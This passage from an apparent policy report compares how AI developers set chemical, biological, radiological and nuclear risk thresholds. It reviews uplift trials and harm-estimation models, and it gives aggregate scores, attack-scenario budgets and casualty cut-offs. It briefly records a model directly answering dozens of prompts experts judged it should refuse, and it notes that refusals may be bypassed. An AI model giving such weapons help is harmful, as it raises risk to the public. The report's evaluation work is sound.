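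Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a lower threshold, the "Tracked Capability Level". It covers the same attackers and scenarios as the higher threshold, but the result is a material risk of CBRN attacks "that could result in significant but not severe harm". OpenAI and Anthropic separate their levels by who the attacker is and how new the weapon is, while Google separates these two by how much harm follows. In the worked example, this would mean two floors for one group of attackers.

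When a model reaches either level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards before it releases the model to outsiders. At the critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

But Google gives no figure for "severe" or "significant", although the new version includes a glossary. One evaluator could put the boundary at 100 deaths and another at 10,000, and both would be applying the policy correctly. Google acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Because all four weapon types share one domain, the definition also doesn't specify how test scenarios should differ between a nerve agent and a stolen radioactive source. Google works out those differences in its internal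 threat modelling.

### Meta and the EU Code of Practice

Meta's practice of starting from catastrophic outcomes has influenced OpenAI, which credits an earlier Meta framework with informing the five criteria it uses to choose its categories. Starting from outcomes determines which scenarios to test but not how large a contribution to them is too large, because a substantial contribution to a scenario that almost never happens may add less risk than a modest contribution to a common one. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in radiological success counts as harmless under the chosen standard, while a doubling of biological success does not.

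The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the only official text that asks developers to test by weapon type and set thresholds by severity. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it when it came out. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Under CBRN, it includes both the risk that a model might significantly lower the barriers for malicious people and the risk that it might significantly increase the impact they can achieve.

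The Code also requires signatories to sort risks into tiers defined by model capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. Separately, they must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough. The Code therefore allows a full two-axis scheme with numerical limits but does not require one, because a signatory could also comply with a capability threshold and a verbal score.

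### Skill and novelty in place of severity

The comparison of developers' levels below omits Meta because Meta grades a model's contribution to a scenario and does not sort its levels by attacker.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Severity in the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices; known biological or chemical threats | Experts; new threats. Or a model that does the whole job itself | "Highly dangerous" at the higher level |
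| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; existing chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams; new weapons | "Catastrophic damages"; at the higher level, COVID-19 or worse |
| Google | People with low to medium resources; any CBRN type | The same people and weapon types | "Significant" at the lower level, "severe" at the higher |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main variables are the attacker's skill and the weapon's novelty. Neither is a measure of harm, but both are related to it. Far more people have a science degree than are world-class weapons specialists, so a model that helps novices could raise both the number of attempts (N) and the rate of success (s). Novelty affects k, because doctors may have no vaccine or treatment for an agent nobody has seen. OpenAI gives more or less this explanation when it links its High threshold to the frequency of attacks and its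 Critical threshold to millions of deaths.

Novelty is only loosely linked to severity, though, since a known virus that spreads easily between people could kill many more than a new toxin that does not spread. Both companies seem aware of this, since each includes wording about severity in its upper level to exclude new but weak weapons. They do less to prevent the opposite error, where a model that helps with a known pandemic pathogen is placed in the same lower level as one that helps with an ordinary poison.

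OpenAI's thresholds also leave a gap between levels. High concerns novices, and Critical concerns new threats or full automation. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were trained people using a known agent, so a model that would have helped them but was too technical for beginners might reach neither level. Such a model is quite possible, since the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained little or nothing from the models on the core sequence, while experts might have gained more. Google's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" would probably cover a group like Aum in its early days, before it became rich.

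A single description cannot be right for two weapon types. In the worked example, the same tolerance for risk allows a factor of 2.5 for chemistry and 1.75 for biology. OpenAI uses one word, "meaningful", for both, and because it relies on biological tests to cover both, a model could reach the chemical limit without anyone noticing.

### Why developers define their levels this way

One reason developers do this is that people can test for skill. OpenAI wants thresholds that "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do", and an uplift trial can measure that help but not a death toll. The worked example supports this, since only one of its five inputs, the effect on s, comes from a test. The other four (N, k, the tolerated probability and the floor) come from judgement or intelligence.

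Another reason is that the companies do not yet know which tests will be adequate. Anthropic writes that it cannot describe in highly specific detail in advance the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for arguments that a model is safe, instead of setting fixed tests and fixed levels of protection. It acknowledges a drawback, that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. A fixed numerical limit would reduce that disagreement only if developers also agreed on how to estimate the risk.

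Anthropic's third reason concerns its competitors. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. In 2026, it explained that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that the world might end up less safe if one company paused while others with weaker protections carried on.

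The worked example shows how this complicates a limit on added risk. Suppose a rival releases a model that raises the biological risk from 2 to 5 in 10,000, and a second company then finishes a model that is just as good. The second model passes if the baseline is what attackers can already use, because it adds close to nothing to that. It fails if the baseline is the world before either model, because it then adds 3 in 10,000. The three companies in the table all use a fixed baseline, so a rival's release cannot keep a model below their thresholds. For Anthropic's CB-2, that baseline is the best models of 2023. A rival's release can still affect what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI stays more protective than that developer. Google also considers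 what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents, and OpenAI makes a similar separation with its two frameworks. This keeps the voluntary policies focused on the worst cases, but a single biology test may then have to serve two severity thresholds, one thousands of times higher than the other, and its result cannot mean the same thing for both.

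Most of these are good reasons not to promise a numerical probability. They are weaker reasons to leave out the severity floor, because setting one requires a decision but no estimate. Anthropic set a floor for CB-2 with one footnote about COVID-19, and its testers did not have to predict how many people any particular weapon would kill. Google could define "severe" by a number of deaths without changing its tests, and the people who review its models before release would then know the size of the harm they were risking.

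## Does AI help differ from one kind of weapon to another?

If AI models helped equally with every weapon type, a developer could run one test, most likely in biology, where the most tests exist, and apply the result to the other three. The bottleneck argument implies that the result would not carry over, but until 2026 hardly anyone had checked by testing several types in the same way.

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of weapon-related help from language models, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts, mixed CBRN topics and found no significant uplift. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a controlled trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The institute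 did not count a 100-person OpenAI trial from 2024 that Gupta and colleagues include, which was also about biology.

Gupta and colleagues' own study, published in July 2026, uses one overall design for all four weapon types. The researchers came from Amazon and from Nemesys Insights, the outside firm that assesses CBRN risks for Amazon, so the developer helped judge its own model. They compared an unreleased model with what people could do using an ordinary search engine.

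### A planning exercise with 527 people

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 took part. Each participant wrote a plan for an attack with one weapon type, and nobody carried out any part of these plans.

Participants had to be non-experts, which the researchers defined separately for each type of weapon. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. The researchers excluded complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's advice, and trained specialists, who they thought already had the knowledge. The second reason is doubtful, because Aum Shinrikyo's biologist was trained and still failed, and a model might well have helped him. For nuclear weapons, the researchers set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear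 science.

The researchers divided the participants for each weapon type into three groups of roughly 45. One group planned for six hours with internet search, then returned on another day and spent four hours revising its plans with the model. Another group planned with internet search and did not return. The last group had the model from the start, and for radiological weapons this group had 35 people.

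This design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people use a model to write a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the group that had the model from the start with everyone who had planned without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use a model to revise a plan they already have. The researchers measured it by comparing the same people's plans before and after revision. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any measured improvement from revision might come from the four extra hours of work.

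The researchers gave participants a weapon, a target and a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker, and asked them to plan the remaining steps of a threat chain that varied by weapon type. In three of the scenarios the attacker aimed to cause at least 100 casualties, so that a plan for a minor attack would not count.

In the nuclear scenario, the goal was instead to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and move it across a border. The researchers reasoned that introductory physics teaches little about weapon design and that the main danger from unskilled people is theft and smuggling. This fits the view that getting fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. But because the goal was to obtain and move material, the nuclear plans included no casualty estimates.

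| Weapon type | Who could take part | Attacker's goal | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | At least one chemistry course, no completed degree | At least 100 casualties | $7,500 |
| Biological | At least one course in microbiology or a related life science, no completed degree | At least 100 serious infections | $7,500 |
| Radiological | At least one course covering radiation, no completed degree in physics or a related field | At least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation | $7,500 |
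| Nuclear | No more than two courses in nuclear science | Fissile material for one weapon, moved to another country | $75,000 |

### What counted as uplift

Technical experts judged the science in each plan, and operational experts, with backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence, the military or the police, judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical side without being caught. At least two experts of each kind graded every plan, and the researchers brought in another when the first two disagreed widely. The graders did not know which plans came from people with access to the model, because staff had removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the grading.

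For each step, the technical experts scored accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance of success. The operational experts estimated the chances that the attacker would complete the step and that security forces would intervene. Everyone rated each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so these ratings correspond to the pᵢ in the threat-chain formula. Both panels then estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except for nuclear plans, the chance that it would cause the intended number of casualties.

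The researchers counted uplift as "material" if at least one measure at one step passed two tests. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to be at least 10% of the length of the scale, such as 10 percentage points on an estimate of success. Generative and revisionist uplift both had to pass both tests, which reduces the effect of the flaw in the revisionist comparison.

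The 10% requirement stops a tiny but statistically reliable difference from setting off an alarm. But it treats a rise of a given size the same wherever it starts, while the effect on an attacker's overall chance of success depends on the starting point. A model that raises the chance of completing an easy step from 60% to 70% meets the requirement, although the attacker's overall chance grows by only a sixth. A model that raises the chance at a bottleneck from 2% to 10% falls two points short, although the overall chance grows fivefold.

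This makes uplift harder to find, particularly in biology. Technical experts gave biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the gap on that measure could not have reached 10 points even if they had given every plan written without the model a zero. The nuclear plans had the same problem, at 8%. Biology could still have shown uplift on other measures, such as the accuracy of a single step, but "no material uplift" is less reassuring for weapon types that experts think novices will almost certainly fail to make.

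### The results for each weapon type

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Gupta and colleagues put the result slightly above their threshold, but they mention only generative uplift when describing it, although their rule requires both kinds. They may have left out the other kind because technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but gave plans that people had revised with it only 17%. The evidence of uplift is therefore strongest for people who start without a plan.

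Chemical plans showed no uplift in the science, but people who revised their chemical plans with the model improved the operational side by an amount that approached the threshold. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four, and nuclear plans showed no material uplift.

The researchers also asked whether the model taught science as well as a teacher with a doctorate. A weapon type met this criterion if experts rated at least 10% of the plans made with the model as expert-level or better, and all four types met it easily.

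| Weapon type | Material uplift | Plans rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (cut-off) | Estimated chance of intended casualties (cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chemical row shows that an expert-level rating does not prove the model helped. More than two-thirds of the plans made with the model reached the expert standard, yet they were not scientifically better than plans made with a search engine. Experts judged only the plans made with the model against that standard, so nobody knows how many of the others would have met it. An expert red team that reads only a model's answers has the same problem, because it can't tell how well people would do without the model.

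Another criterion gave nearly the same result for every type of weapon. A program searched the participants' conversations with the model for exchanges that combined instructional words such as "procedure" with scientific ones such as "gram", and it found them for 96% to 98% of the plans.

After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified, and updated the system that filters its conversations. Gupta and colleagues say that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested by the same method, but they give no scores. A developer that had tested only biology would have had no reason to make either change.

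### How much to read into the differences

Gupta and colleagues conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently." Their comparison within each weapon type is good, because people with and without the model had the same scenario and graders. Comparisons across types are much weaker, because almost everything besides the weapon type also changed.

For example, the researchers used past plots to set the cut-offs in the last two columns of the table, which mark when a plan is reliable enough to worry about. A database of past plots contains 387 chemical cases in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent, and they did so in 214, or about 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots, about 7%, led to a release. Amazon's model therefore had to reach 55% for chemical weapons but only 7% for radiological ones. If the researchers had applied the chemical figure to every type, none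 would have passed. If they had applied the radiological figure, the chemical and nuclear plans would have passed too, and the biological plans would have been right at the cut-off.

The casualty cut-offs have another problem, because the database contains no radiological or biological attack that caused 100 casualties. The worst radiological plot caused 50, and the researchers used that one case in 42 as an upper bound. For biology, they used four plots with ten or more casualties as a substitute.

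Still, the radiological plans had the highest estimated chances of success whatever the cut-off, so the cut-offs alone did not produce the result. The radiological group's smaller size made uplift harder to detect, but it did not produce the result either.

Radiological planners had to have taken a course that covered radiation, whereas nuclear planners needed no science background. If a model helps most when its user knows just enough to ask good questions, the difference between the radiological and nuclear results could be due as much to the participants as to the weapons.

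More seriously, the study used only one scenario for each weapon type. The chemical result concerns one agent, one kind of target and one imaginary attacker. Stealing an industrial chemical and making a nerve agent are very different tasks, so the results of two chemical scenarios might have differed as much as the chemical and radiological results did. The study therefore cannot show how much of the variation comes from the weapon type and how much from the scenario.

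That weakens the case for dividing the tests by weapon type, but it doesn't support using a single test. If AI help varies from scenario to scenario, a developer needs more than four tests. Gupta and colleagues found that generative and revisionist uplift were significant in opposite directions for at least one weapon type, so whether AI helps can depend on whether the user already had a plan.

### The graders who worked on several types

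The graders offer another way to look at the differences. Gupta and colleagues count 46 technical experts, 12 each for chemical and biological weapons and 11 each for radiological and nuclear, plus 32 operational experts. That makes 78, yet they also give a total of 67. The gap is exactly 11. They say that the radiological and nuclear technical experts "largely coincided", so the likeliest explanation is that they counted the same eleven people twice. (A smaller discrepancy, between 527 participants and group sizes that add up to 531, has no such obvious explanation.)

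Here one panel could grade two weapon types, and one pool of operational experts could serve all four, which is evidence against the argument that every type needs its own experts. The nuclear evidence is weak, though, because the scenario was about obtaining and smuggling material, which people with long careers at reactors can judge. A test of weapon design would have needed graders with security clearances. Chemistry and biology kept separate technical panels.

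The same technical experts, or nearly the same, rated 68% of radiological plans as expert-level but only 26% of nuclear ones, so differences in graders' strictness can hardly explain that gap. Such differences might explain the gap between chemistry and biology, which different people graded.

The ratings from the operational experts, who judged planning, secrecy and logistics, vary much less. On average they gave the plans made with the model a 23% chance of delivering a chemical weapon, 25% for a biological one and 25% for a radiological one. The nuclear figure was lower, at 14%, and its scenario was about smuggling. The technical experts, who judged the science, gave 11%, 7%, 23% and 8%, in the same order.

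These are ratings of finished plans, not measures of uplift, so they do not show that the model's operational help was equal across weapon types. They do fit the idea that some steps are common to every weapon and that one test could cover them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) is also consistent with this idea. Experts in AI and nuclear security identified three abilities that could in theory weaken nuclear safeguards, including combining large amounts of information to find vulnerabilities, and the Forum notes that none of the three is unique to nuclear risks. The Forum also says it is inherently difficult to tell whether AI could substantially increase nuclear risks at all, and Gupta and colleagues' smuggling scenario does not settle that question.

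### What Amazon tested a year earlier

Amazon's previous public evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), assessed the company's most capable model of the time against Amazon's CBRN threshold. That threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the benchmarks covered only the first two, so they could miss help with radiological or nuclear weapons. Two of the benchmarks were sets of multiple-choice questions, one on hazardous biology and one on hazardous chemistry. The other two tested whether the model could correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols.

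The expert part of Nova Premier's evaluation covered only biology. Nemesys Insights selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery, and three specialists blind-scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

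Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. The 2025 evaluation had no control group, so its scores measure how good the answers were but not whether a person with a search engine could have done as well. That comparison can matter, since good chemical answers in the 2026 study came with no scientific uplift. The 2025 evaluation also would not have revealed whether Nova Premier was unusually helpful with radiological plans. Krishna and colleagues called it a limited exploratory analysis and promised more rigorous studies.

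One of those came in January 2026, when *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nemesys had run an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons, in the scientific and technical parts of planning, and Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. It looks very much like the study that Gupta and colleagues published six months later, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as independent confirmations, although the number of participants differs and neither paper identifies them as the same study.

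Amazon nonetheless judged that Nova 2.0 Lite remained below its overall CBRN threshold. Gupta and colleagues likewise describe their result as below the threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Both verdicts depend on how a developer combines the results for four weapon types into one. On a literal reading, sufficient help with any one type crosses a threshold about producing "a CBRN weapon". An overall verdict can also hide which type caused the concern. Separate thresholds for each type would have avoided the ambiguity.

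Benchmark scores also changed differently by subject between the two Amazon models. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the hazardous chemistry questions, up from Nova Premier's 66%, but 82% on the biology questions, down from 84%. A developer who tested only biology would have concluded that the newer model knew slightly less.

### A later evaluation with two weapon types

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published its safety tests of Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report lists biological and chemical weapons as separate risks and does not list radiological or nuclear weapons. Reflection tested biology much more extensively than chemistry, using several benchmarks, tests in which the model worked with software tools, a test of refusals and an uplift trial. The main published test for chemistry was one multiple-choice benchmark, the same 408 questions that Amazon had used.

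The scores are further evidence that test results for one weapon type cannot substitute for results for another. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and a rival model, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%. On the chemistry questions, Beam scored 62.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 77.5%. The two benchmarks have different formats, and the chemistry questions are public, so they may have been in some models' training data. Even so, inferring chemistry ability from the biology scores would have missed the 15-point gap. OpenAI makes roughly that inference when it uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical risk.

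Reflection's uplift trial had 20 participants, ten using Beam and ten using another open model, Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a known pandemic virus, and an expert graded the plans using a scoring guide from Nemesys. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total score.

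Reflection's trial does not support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because it was too small and had no group limited to a search engine. It compared one model with another, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared a model with the internet. It also recruited people with no background in science or engineering, many of whom Gupta and colleagues would probably have turned away as unable to use the advice. The two trials, which both tested biological planning and involved Nemesys, therefore answer different questions about different people. Comparing Beam's result with Amazon's radiological one would be even less informative.

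### The radiological result under a higher floor

Whether the radiological finding should worry a developer depends on the severity floor. Gupta and colleagues set theirs at 100 casualties, which can include people who survive. The goal of their radiological scenario was to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, some of whom might become seriously ill and most of whom might survive. The accident in Goiânia killed four people but contaminated more than 200, so it would exceed that floor if everyone contaminated were counted.

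An attack of this size could qualify under California's much lower floor if enough of the exposed people were badly hurt, or if the clean-up cost enough. It would not qualify under the floor of thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. To count there, the model would have to help someone cause a radiological attack many times larger than any in the database, and the study offers no evidence about whether it could.

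The 2026 study found the least uplift for biological weapons and the most for radiological weapons. If the threshold for harm is 100 casualties, this is some reason to think Anthropic was wrong to concentrate on biology first. It is very little reason if the threshold is thousands of deaths, because a small increase in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large increase in the chance of a radiological attack that kills a handful of people.

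The biological result is little evidence about pandemics either. The disease in the scenario does not normally spread between people, so an attack could harm only those it reached directly. The disease is a reasonable choice when the minimum harm being tested for is 100 serious infections. To test for millions of deaths, a developer would have needed a scenario with a contagious agent, and probably a better-funded attacker than one person with $7,500.

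A developer cannot run this study once and apply the results to any floor it chooses, because the floor determined which agent, attacker and budget the researchers wrote into each scenario. If Amazon raised the floor to 1,000 deaths, it would probably drop the radiological scenario, rewrite the biological one and have to find another basis for its cut-offs, since the database has no biological or radiological plot that caused even 100 casualties.

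## Can test results be turned into estimates of harm?

A developer that limits risk by severity has to know how much a model adds to the yearly probability of an attack that kills, say, 1,000 people. Estimating this from a test score means going from the score to how much useful help a person gets from the model, then from that help to a working weapon, from the weapon to a successful attack, and from the attack to a number of deaths. The estimates for each step are multiplied together, so if one is uncertain by a factor of ten, the final estimate is too. Researchers have measured some of these steps, mostly in biology, and have asked experts to estimate the rest.

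### From a score to useful help

One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, the life-science model it released to approved organisations in October 2026, is a set of questions about biological risk developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model got 78.3% right when OpenAI took its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. The score was 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. OpenAI's indicative mark for High capability on this test is 80%, so the model passed only with this adjustment. With the adjustment it passed three of four such marks, and OpenAI kept it at High.

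GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Astra's raw score on the same questions was 63.3%, fifteen points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6's, because Astra refused 29.2% of them and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The right score to use in an estimate of harm depends on whether an attacker can get past the refusals, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

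OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific abilities and are not a full examination of a model's capacity to cause biological harm. The 80% mark doesn't show how many more novices would succeed with a model that scores 85% than with one that scores 75%. It works more like a tripwire, and OpenAI has treated a model as High without proof that it meets the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in that class in 2025. In an explanation preserved by ConductAtlas, the company said it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm and was taking a precaution.

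Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about Claude Opus 4, describing the new safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Being unable to rule out a danger is a good enough reason to switch on safeguards, but it can't be used in a probability calculation, because "we can't rule it out" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

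Trials with people come closer to measuring how much a model helps its user. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

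Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives Virology Capabilities Test scores that appear to come from the same study. Novices using models scored 28%, and leading experts had scored about 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may not have had the latest models, but it suggests that a model's benchmark score can be about twice what an untrained person scores when using the model, even on the same questions. That gap could shrink as people get better at using models, without any change in the models' own scores.

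### From a written plan to laboratory work

Anthropic ran trials in which people planned for a biological weapon, some using only basic internet resources and others also using Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. People using the Claude 4 models, Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that the graders classed as critical failures. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

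In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many people think, though it acknowledged that the experiment was very small and the tasks fairly easy.

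Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

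If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which an attacker working alone could not count on. The researchers don't claim a significant result. They concluded that the protocol was too easy, because almost nobody should be able to pass a good test of uplift without AI, and that studies of this kind should drop significance tests and record in detail where people fail. In early sessions they had tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

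The trial by Hong and colleagues avoided both weaknesses because it was far larger and its tasks were much harder. They had registered the completion rate for the core sequence in advance as the main result. It was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Taken alone, this result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

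| Laboratory trial | People | AI available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | A version of Claude | No sign of uplift; everyone did well |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | After two attempts, 4 of 5 finished with AI and 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others, plus GPT-5 for the last two weeks | 4 of 77 finished the core sequence with AI and 5 of 76 without |

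The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

There were signs that the models helped with the easier parts. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. However, people with models considered them less useful by the eighth week than in the second, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

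Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) make a good case in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the need to learn laboratory skills by hand explains only part of this result. If it were the whole explanation, better models would change little. The three, who work at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the five tasks. The task began with choosing starting materials, which a person can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the people with models had chosen correctly but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill.

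The notebooks are evidence against that. Many of the 56 had asked for several candidates, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice about which candidates to use. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work, so 41% might be too high for everybody else.

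Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. If they are right, the relationship between benchmark score and laboratory success changes as models improve, so a developer could not measure it once and reuse the result. Laboratory success may stay near zero until models stop making one particular kind of error, then rise quickly.

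Even a participant who completed every task in this trial would have been far from making a weapon. Participants worked with a harmless virus in an equipped laboratory and did each task separately. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. All three laboratory trials concern biology, so they provide no way to convert test results into estimates of harm from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

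### From a weapon to an attack

Most people who could make a biological weapon never try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Some experts find this reassuring. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that people with the skills to make such a weapon don't necessarily want to use one.

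How reassuring this is depends on who gains the ability. People who spend years earning a doctorate are a selected group, and their restraint may be a poor guide to how everyone else would behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a potentially large number of people are malicious but of average ability, and worries that AI could give them the skill they lack. Testing a model cannot settle whether he is right.

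An attacker who has a weapon must also use it competently, and testers have paid less attention to this stage. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations cover. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, if the cult had released its nerve agent as it first planned. The chemistry would have been the same, so a test of whether a model could help with it would give the same score in both cases.

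### From an attack to deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) completed the calculation for one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He wrote the report at the Centre for the Governance of AI and was also a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues. He asked what would happen if an AI system enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers write satisfactory operational plans.

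His model multiplies several quantities for each of three groups: biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The table gives his figures for the second group. The last column, added here, lists the kind of evidence that could provide each number.

| Quantity | Without the AI | With the AI | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20 million | 20 million | Population statistics |
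| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | A laboratory trial |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Judgement, informed by past cases |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Judgement |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Judgement, informed by past epidemics |

Leaving aside the chance that somebody stops the attacker, which the model also includes, the expected number of attempts by graduates rises 22-fold. A factor of eleven comes from ability, which a trial could measure, and a factor of two from Righetti's assumption that an easier attack would tempt more people.

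Across all three groups, he estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if nobody adds safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That conclusion is disputable because the 12,000 is an average over many years with no epidemic and a rare epidemic with perhaps millions of deaths, and OpenAI's definition includes no rule for treating an average.

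His 90% range for the yearly probability with the AI is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and the bottom of that range equals his central estimate without the AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) then reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% without the AI to 0.6% with it, and their range with the AI was 0.1% to 3.3%. They had already seen Righetti's structure and numbers, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

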